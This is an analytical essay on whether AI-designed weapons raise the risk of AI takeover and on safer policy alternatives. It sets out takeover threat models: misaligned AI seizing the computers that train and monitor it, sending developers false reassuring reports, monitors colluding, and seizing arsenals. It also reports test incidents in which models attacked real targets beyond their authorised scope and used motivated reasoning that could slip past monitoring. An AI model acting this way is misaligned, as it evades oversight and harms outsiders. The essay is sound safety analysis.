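Bogosian's description of an artillery unit suggests that soldiers refuse orders on principle less often than people might hope. An observer asks for fire, a separate centre checks that it will not hit civilians or friendly troops, and gun crews carry out the request, but nobody stops to consider whether the whole operation is moral. Still, the procedure includes several people who would probably notice if the target were their own headquarters, and a takeover would have to get past all of them.

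Engineers could try to design weapons that can refuse orders, as Bogosian's comparison with soldiers implies, but they would have to decide which orders. A weapon that always obeyed would serve whoever had captured the command network. If it could refuse any order, it might refuse to stand down. One compromise is to let it refuse orders to fire but not orders to stop. That would prevent some unlawful attacks, but an enemy who learned to send the stop order could stop the whole force from firing.

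### Does it matter whether AI can reach existing weapons?

Shulman thinks the crucial loss of control would come before any robot fired a weapon. Developers' controls over AI, including the software that trains and monitors it, all run on computers. If misaligned AI systems took over those computers, they could change the controls and send their developers reassuring reports. They could do this without leaving their data centres, while people who believed the systems were safe built them more computers and robots.

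The AI systems could then wait until they controlled enough factories and weapons to take over almost immediately. They might act sooner if they expected people to discover them or newer AI to replace them. In that case they would have few machines of their own and would depend on methods that need more knowledge than equipment, such as hacking, threats of biological attack and bargains with governments.

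If Shulman is right, guarding the weapons is no substitute for guarding the computers that train and monitor AI. But his account assumes that AI systems assigned to watch one another would instead cooperate against people. That is plausible if they all come from one developer and share the same faulty training. It is less likely if they come from separate developers, although similar training methods could still give them similar faults.

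Turchin and Denkenberger give a more general reason to expect AI to seek weapons. An AI with far-reaching aims will have potential opponents, including its creators, governments and other AI systems. Whatever its aims, it will be more likely to achieve them if it can defeat those opponents. They apply this reasoning even to a benevolent AI that wants to protect everyone. They also expect an AI that cooperates with a military to do better than one that rebels early, because it can improve itself without also fighting its owners. It could turn against them after they had helped it win.

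The argument is strongest for AI with unlimited aims. A system that wanted only to finish a task would have fewer reasons to fight anyone. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) disputes the related assumption that capable AI with goals will naturally try to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise part of this difficulty, which is that an AI may be unable to control a more capable successor it builds. But their argument does not require every AI to seek power, because one that did could be enough to cause a disaster.

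Their definition of military means is also broad enough to cover any tool that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so hacking counts as well as missiles. An AI could therefore fit their theory without needing the leader's arsenal. They report an opposing view from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI would avoid building its own military infrastructure because people would see it. He considers it more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or build something very small. If he is right, existing weapons become more important.

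When Kokotajlo listed future weapons in 2020, he added that persuasion, politics and ideology were by far the most likely means of AI takeover. Yet in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would get worse but not collapse. The two views are compatible, since an AI might need to persuade only a few important people. Shulman is more cautious, and says that persuasion is no "magic weapon" but could be decisive when combined with other methods. A large automated arsenal would also increase the power an AI could gain by persuading the people who command it.

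A commenter on *Limit intelligent weapons* objects that giving an AI weapons does not decide whether humanity survives. The commenter reasons that if people can eventually stop an AI that misuses weapons, the result may be terrible but humanity survives. If they can never stop it, the AI could have acquired weapons on its own. Bogosian similarly argues that a very advanced AI could build its own robots or use technologies nobody has yet imagined.

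People's ability to stop an AI system depends partly on what it controls. They might be able to switch it off by cutting the power to its data centre, but not if it already commanded the drones guarding the building. Making its own weapons would also take time. Even a superhuman designer would have to obtain materials and wait for factories, and people might discover the work before it was finished. Taking over an existing arsenal would avoid much of that delay.

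However, weapons alone would not keep an AI running. Another commenter points out that an AI that launched a few nuclear weapons would probably alarm people into shutting down the data centres it needed. Shulman thinks a misaligned AI could risk destroying civilisation only if it had machines that could rebuild the industry the AI depends on. With present technology, such machines would take up an enormous amount of space. Automated factories may therefore matter as much as the weapons they produce.

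Existing weapons would probably make the most difference to an AI that was capable enough to exploit them but could not yet build its own quickly. The leader's AI could be at this level while the leader was trying to go slowly. Such an AI might succeed in taking over only because the leader had already built drones that a superhuman system might not need.

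## What evidence is there that AI systems could or would do this?

The evidence on whether AI systems could or would take control of weapons against people's will comes from hacking tests and war games, none of which involved real weapons. The hacking tests use simulated company networks to measure how well AI can hack when researchers ask it to. In accidents during such tests, some models have also attacked people they were never asked to attack. War games in which language models play heads of state give some idea of how a model might use weapons if a government put it in command.

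### Hacking a company's network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and lets AI try to break into them. The hardest network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a company with good security. AISI's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the design went through a security review and that nobody planted a way in.

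Two OpenAI models broke in anyway, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It is fairly safe to assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78 percent of the time, because a model with a lower success rate would have less than about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

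AI systems have quickly become better at hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April only Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Even a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in only six of ten attempts (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

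The conditions of the December test favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)). The lack of a security team may matter most, because GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might give attentive staff time to notice the intruder and disconnect the machines it was using. AISI said that models in its earlier test networks were not penalised for setting off alerts, so they had little reason to be stealthy.

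On the other hand, the quickest run cost only about $50 in computing. If real defenders caught 95 percent of attempts, twenty attempts at that price would cost about $1,000, and there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.95²⁰). The early failures would probably make the defenders more alert, though.

Tests on real products have had more modest results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

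### How a weapons network differs

The public test most like breaking into a weapons system is probably Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. Like weapons, such systems use computers to run physical machinery. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to break into Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Cooling Tower is a simulation, and military systems have protections that most factories lack.

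Many weapons systems have no connection to the internet, so an attacker must find another way in, such as a maintenance laptop, a software update or a radio link. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was cut off from the internet, but people planned that attack over a long period. Models solve problems like Zero Energy by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. An AI outside an isolated network could not see the results, so it would have to plan everything in advance or get a copy of itself running inside. A copy of one of the largest models would need far more computing power than a missile base is likely to have.

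Some military computers are very old. Part of the American nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Old equipment often has unfixed flaws, but an AI would have little public information to learn about it from and few connections through which to reach it. Nuclear weapons also have safeguards outside the network, such as rules that require two people to act together, and codes.

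Isolation and age have not generally made American weapons secure. In a 2018 audit, GAO found that Pentagon testers had discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic. The Pentagon may have fixed many of these problems since, but its weapons stay in service for decades. The testers were human experts, and today's AI can do much of what such testers did.

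The weapons strategy would probably make this problem worse. Old missile silos can work with few outside connections, but a fleet of interceptors in orbit or a swarm of drones needs a modern network to share data. That network would be more like the kind the Astra models broke into. Hacking from outside is only one of the five routes to an AI takeover of weapons. The Astra models gained some extra access by accident, whereas an AI that had helped design a weapon would already know its software in detail.

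### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented example so far of AI acting against people's wishes comes from a test at AISI.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The team found that AI agents in a routine hacking test had targeted real people and organisations on the internet, and it contained the incident within about an hour (AISI's *Incident Report*). AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and agents took such actions in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*).

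In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had also switched off the model's safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, which AISI no longer does as standard. Mythos 5 therefore had permission to attack the simulated network, but not these targets. Its behaviour was closer to that of a soldier who fires on the wrong house during an authorised raid than to that of a soldier who mutinies. A weapon that chose its own targets could still do great damage in this way.

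### Did Mythos 5 know that its target was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would reflect a factual mistake and be only weak evidence of the model's inclinations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident at AISI to find out (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

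A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

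Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. But when it resumed work, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 facts in its summary. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 replays, or 12 percent. Operators would normally give such an instruction more prominently, so it might work better in practice, but a 12 percent failure rate would be too high for a weapon ordered to hold its fire.

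Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it usually cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on.

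Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may reward models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish, true or not. They have only indirect evidence for this, because they do not know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's investigation of other incidents also found that Mythos 5 was biased towards deciding that its targets were simulated.

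If this explanation is right, Mythos 5 had no plan to gain power and no hostility towards the maintainer, which slightly eases the worry about a deliberate takeover. But it also suggests that people may struggle to supervise military AI by reading its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the attack, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A targeting system that reasoned its way to the false conclusion that a hospital was a barracks could mislead its overseers in the same way, without intending to.

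### Are newer models better behaved?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented hacking challenges. Each model began with notes about earlier failed attempts, and had chances to attack people and organisations outside the challenge. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason it gave for stopping in other runs.

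| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
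| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of bad behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome them. The attack rate did rise in OpenAI's later models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

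Anthropic's newer models appear much less likely to attack. Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300, compared with 60 percent of runs for Mythos 5. However, the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot separate the two with any confidence, and they would need a test that the newer models could not recognise to settle the question.

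OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both could be right, since they used different tests. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave more carefully if it believed it was on the real internet. But Mythos 5 believed that a real person was fake, so a model's belief that its target is fake is not a reliable excuse.

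Even a very low rate of unauthorised attacks could matter in an armed force that used AI on a large scale. If AI agents carried out 1,000 comparable tasks a day and misbehaved as often as Mythos 5.1 did in this test, they would make about three unauthorised attacks a day. Opus 5.5 made none in 300 runs, but a model that attacked 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result (0.99³⁰⁰). Most military tasks would give an AI less opportunity to attack outsiders than a hacking challenge does, so the real rate could be much lower. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking challenges and do not claim that their results apply elsewhere.

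### Other attacks on real systems

Several other companies' tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As in AISI's test, the models ran without their usual safeguards.

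The four cases are easier to excuse than the July incident because the people running the tests had misinformed the models. But Anthropic did not notice the problem when it happened. It found one case from January 2026 only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. This suggests that such cases are rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything real.

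OpenAI had a comparable incident in 2026, when its models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that the problem affects more than one developer.

These cases are the nearest real equivalents to Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which killed its operator for obstructing its mission. The models exceeded their authority during an assigned task, and some broke into real systems. Nobody has reported that any of them tried to keep control of those systems or sought weapons. Developers were also able to stop the models and search their records afterwards, which might be impossible after a successful takeover.

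### Language models in command of nuclear weapons

Researchers have also studied what language models do when they already have authority over weapons, by letting them play national leaders in simulated crises.

The first well-known study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, put language models in charge of fictional countries and found that several of them tended to escalate conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises that study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that small changes to the scenario greatly affected the models' behaviour.

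Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer games in which reputation and deception could matter, so he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, then announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

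At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent included threats of a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
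|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a rule replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. The rule applied occasionally, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

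In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as an alert, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every appearance and won 75 percent of its games against other models. Claude and Gemini had sometimes mistaken its earlier restraint for weakness. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure. He did not run the same scenario both with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios could explain some of the change.

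This finding matters for the weapons strategy because a leader using weapons to gain time would also face a deadline, the day its rival catches up. In Payne's scenarios about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, as Fearon's declining country might. But Payne had strongly hinted at that answer by telling them that the opportunity might not come again.

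### Is it only a game?

The models in these studies may have treated the scenarios as games rather than real crises. Payne calls them "deliberately artificial". They involve fictional countries and rules under which a player who makes concessions loses, and the outcome has no consequences after the last turn. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and described one as unpredictable and willing to take risks. The models may have been playing the roles he wrote, perhaps drawing on the many books on nuclear strategy in their training data.

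This is a good reason not to read the 95 percent figure as a forecast. A model asked to advise a real president might be far more cautious, and the president could ignore it. The three models are also fairly old, and their successors may be more or less cautious. But the large differences between the models suggest that the rules of the game don't fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about defending an ally, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and posturing. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of a strategic attack within 16 turns.

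AISI's replays weaken the objection further. Recklessness confined to games is reassuring only if models can reliably tell a game from reality, and Mythos 5 could not, or at least did not act as if it could. An AI adviser that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might recommend a nuclear strike it would otherwise never recommend. Armed forces often hold exercises that are meant to look real, so there would be many chances for confusion. Models sometimes make this mistake in ordinary work too. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported signs that a model believed it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic.

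Payne's games are much weaker evidence that an AI would seize weapons from its commanders. The models played the commanders, so they had nobody to disobey. They deceived their opponents, and Claude often did more than it had announced once the stakes were high, but the rules allowed this and any human player might have done the same. The games are better evidence that a government could hand authority to an AI that follows its instructions and still end up in a nuclear war it did not want.

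### What nobody has tested in public

No AI system is publicly known to have taken control of a weapon against its commanders' will. This is weak evidence of safety, since few AI systems have had both the skill and the opportunity to do this. The models that broke into Zero Energy are only months old, and most armed forces still keep AI away from the controls of their most powerful weapons.

There has also been little public testing of AI on military systems. AISI's ranges imitate companies and industrial plants. Armed forces may have run similar tests on weapons networks, but they would have good reasons to keep the results secret, particularly if the AI broke in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do nearly as well against a drone fleet's control network as it did against Zero Energy, or would fail completely.

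Before committing to the weapons strategy, a government could have a model try to break into an isolated copy of a real weapon's network while trained defenders tried to stop it. This would measure the model's ability fairly well. Whether the model would choose to seize a weapon would be harder to test, because the government would need to offer it a chance to seize one that it believed was real, and the newest models increasingly recognise such tests.

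## Are there safer ways to gain the same time?

A government that liked the weapons strategy could make it less dangerous by changing the weapons or the AI that designs them. It could also try to convince rivals that it would not use its new strength to crush them, or gain the time in some other way.

### Design tools that cannot plan

The leader could design its weapons with narrow AI, which does only one kind of task. A program that predicts how air flows over a missile has no information about commanders or computer networks, so it could not plan to seize the missile. Its predictions could still be wrong, but engineers would catch many of the errors in ordinary testing.

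The drawback of narrow tools is that they would save less time. If they made a fifth of the work in a ten-year weapons programme ten times faster, the programme would still take 8.2 years by Amdahl's law, compared with 4.6 years if general AI sped up 60 percent of the work by the same factor. Most of the savings Pimpale expects come from replacing engineers and office staff, which requires general systems. Engineers in a hurry would also be tempted to let a general model operate the narrow tools, which would bring back much of the danger.

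### Weapons that can only defend

Short-range interceptors beside a data centre cannot reach another country. An AI that captured them could shoot down passing aircraft but could not use them to conquer anyone. The limit on their range is physical, so nobody can remove it by changing the software.

Longer-range weapons would need artificial limits. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss "active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons that can fire only after they detect an attack. They also consider geofencing, which would disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace. American nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but the government holds the codes, so the locks do not restrain the government.

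An active shield unlocks only when it detects an attack, so its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real one to keep it locked. A misaligned AI able to forge the evidence could also fire it. A geofence is harder to fool because it depends only on the weapon's location. Patell and Guest point out that, with either limit, rivals would need to check that the leader was not building unrestricted copies and did not have many other weapons without such limits.

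A weapon that never fires first can still help its owner attack, as Pimpale's shield would by stopping retaliation after a disarming first strike.

### Isolated weapons and human launch authority

Keeping weapons off shared networks would close the easiest route for an AI breaking in from outside, but it suits missile silos better than interceptors in orbit. It also would not remove a flaw that an AI left in a weapon while designing it.

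The leader could also require a person to authorise every launch. This protects best if the person has to do something physical, such as turning a key that closes a circuit, because software that controls a screen can fake a click. But people are slow, and waiting for them would require a much larger fleet of orbital interceptors.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political promise with no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. It does not cover conventional weapons, interceptors, or AI that warns and advises leaders, so a president could order a nuclear strike because an AI system had reported an imaginary attack and still not break it. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, since the relevant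 software is inside secret command posts. Even so, the statement required very little of either government, and it gives officers in both countries something to cite if a superior wants to automate the decision.

### Software with mathematical proofs

Engineers can formally verify a weapon's software as well as test it. They write an exact description of what the program must do or must never do, then prove mathematically that the code fits it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody tested.

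The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to make real aircraft harder to hack in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter, using formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They also divided the software into partitions so that an intruder in one part could not reach the rest. They then turned to Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter that its engineers believed was immune to hacking. A team of friendly hackers quickly took over its flight-control computer.

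After the researchers rebuilt Little Bird's software in the same way, the hackers spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. DARPA then let them start inside the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. *HACMS*, DARPA's history of the programme, reports that they failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which Little Bird flew its whole course without the safety pilot touching the controls.

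These attackers were people, and today's AI could try far more ideas in six weeks. But if a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, it rules out a flaw however clever the attacker is. The main obstacle to such proofs used to be labour. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core program that HACMS researchers used to keep one piece of software from affecting another.

AI has now removed much of that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering a complete program on x86 chips, which are much more widely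 used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project.

Both projects examined compiled code, the instructions a chip runs. That would help against an AI designer that plants flaws. Ken Thompson showed that a flaw can be hidden in the compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into those instructions. With a proof about the instructions themselves, people do not have to trust the compiler, or the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker would reject a false step.

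However, the proofs cover only a small part of what makes software secure. Claude's proofs apply to 239 entry points, about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, but only in a mathematical model of the chip and operating system, and a real chip might differ from that model.

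In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For example, a missile whose software never crashes can still fly to the wrong city. If an AI also wrote the description of what the software should do, it could leave out the most important property, so people would have to write that description themselves or at least understand it. Verified code can also receive harmful instructions through legitimate channels. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack on drones that the HACMS approach does not stop by itself.

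The largest gap in what can be proved is the AI model that chooses targets. Nobody knows how to express "attacks only legitimate targets" mathematically, let alone prove it about a model with billions of parameters. Engineers could put a small verified program between the model and the trigger that blocks firing until someone turns a key. This would be a strong barrier to an AI that broke in or stopped obeying, but it would not stop one that persuaded someone to turn the key.

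### Promises of restraint

Safer weapons could still frighten a rival into a preventive attack. Such an attack is less likely if the leading country can credibly promise not to exploit its strength. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise to refrain from "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

Some of the proposals would be fairly easy to start. American officials could regularly reassure their foreign counterparts, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they train their models to follow. Congress could take more control over decisions to go to war, but old legal definitions might not cover new weapons. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than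 a week. A strike by AI-designed weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no troops and be over in an hour.

A government's promise not to dominate its rivals is hard to trust, because an aggressive government would promise the same. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also spend the money to stop them attacking first. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it was strong, or lose an election.

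The United States would have more to lose by breaking a promise not to attack its rivals if it kept many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It would use the chips remotely, and the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. However, an attacker strong enough to overpower a rival might seize the chips at the same time, or might no longer need them.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what it faces. In their model, the rival attacks if the harm it expects from being trampled exceeds the harm from war. If being trampled would be five times as bad as war, the rival should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance of each of three things (that such dominance is possible, that the United States would then achieve it, and that the United States would then abuse it),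 the combined chance is 12.5 percent and the rival doesn't attack. Successful weapons research might make the rival certain of the first two, leaving only American intentions in doubt. The chance would then be 50 percent, and to prevent an attack the United States would have to convince the rival that abuse was less than 20 percent likely.

Openness can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more information about secret weapons developed with AI, but warn that announcing this plan could alert rivals that such weapons were coming.

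### Caps on interceptors

A limit on interceptors is easier to check than a promise, because satellites can photograph silos and radars can track objects in orbit. It would also let the leader keep some protection against a small attack or an accidental launch.

The number of interceptors a cap allows matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a rival has 20 warheads left after a first strike, and each interceptor has an independent 55 percent chance of success. With 100 interceptors, the number the ABM Treaty allowed at one site, the leader could fire five at each warhead and would have a 69 percent chance of stopping all 20. With the 44 that the United States has now, the chance would be about 2 percent. Decoys would lower both figures, but a rival that feared a first strike would have reason to insist on a cap close to today's level.

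A cap would also have to count kill vehicles, since one interceptor might carry dozens. Inspectors would need to look inside the interceptors to count them. Caps can also end quickly. The ABM Treaty let either side leave with six months' notice, which is about as long as the current American lead in AI.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union by promising to share the Strategic Defense Initiative once it worked. He argued that if both countries had shields, neither would have to fear the other's missiles.

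Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's promise to share American missile defence technology. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he told Reagan that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan was probably sincere, but he could not bind the later presidents who would be in office when the system was ready. American officials would also have had a strong reason to break the promise, because anyone who received the technology could study how to defeat it. And the Soviet Union would have been vulnerable in the years between the first American deployment and its own.

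A leader in AI that offered to share its shield would face the same doubts. A rival might also fear that the AI-written software contained a hidden way to switch the shield off. Even sharing information has proved difficult. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow to exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened.

### Security and export controls

The leader could avoid these problems by gaining time in ways that don't involve weapons. Better security is the least provocative. A rival that stole the weights of the leader's newest model would have that model immediately, though it would still need chips to run it. If such a theft had a 30 percent chance of happening in the next year and would wipe out a seven-month lead, the expected loss would be 2.1 months. Cutting the chance to 10 percent would save 1.4 months. A company can restrict access to its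 weights within weeks, but stopping a determined intelligence service could take years. Even if the weights were secure, staff could take research secrets to a competitor, and rivals could train their own models on the model's public answers, which is called distillation.

Export controls on chips could gain more time. If they slowed the rival's progress by a quarter, the rival would need 9.3 months instead of 7 to catch a leader that stopped completely (7 ÷ 0.75). If the leader continued at half speed, the rival would need 28 months instead of 14 (7 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)). The effect would build up over a year or more, because the rival would keep the chips it already had. It might also smuggle chips, make its own or find more efficient methods.

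Export controls are also vulnerable to lobbying at home. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the chipmaker NVIDIA successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in the magnets in missiles and drone motors. A leader also pursuing the weapons strategy would then be short of rare earths just when it wanted to build weapons in large numbers.

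### Kokotajlo's Plan A

An agreement to slow AI research could gain far more time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions and make developers publish how they train their models. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts, and developers would put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

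80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, explains how the United States and China would check on each other. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the owner cheated, the rival could destroy them there without killing anyone. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival.

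Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. At those odds, a ten-year delay is an expected gain of six months to two years, so even an unlikely agreement compares well with a seven-month lead. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. He also expects AI to fully automate AI research by about the end of 2028, which leaves little time to negotiate. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so this might slow both countries before any deal.

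Washington and Beijing could each find a deal hard to accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but might be unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

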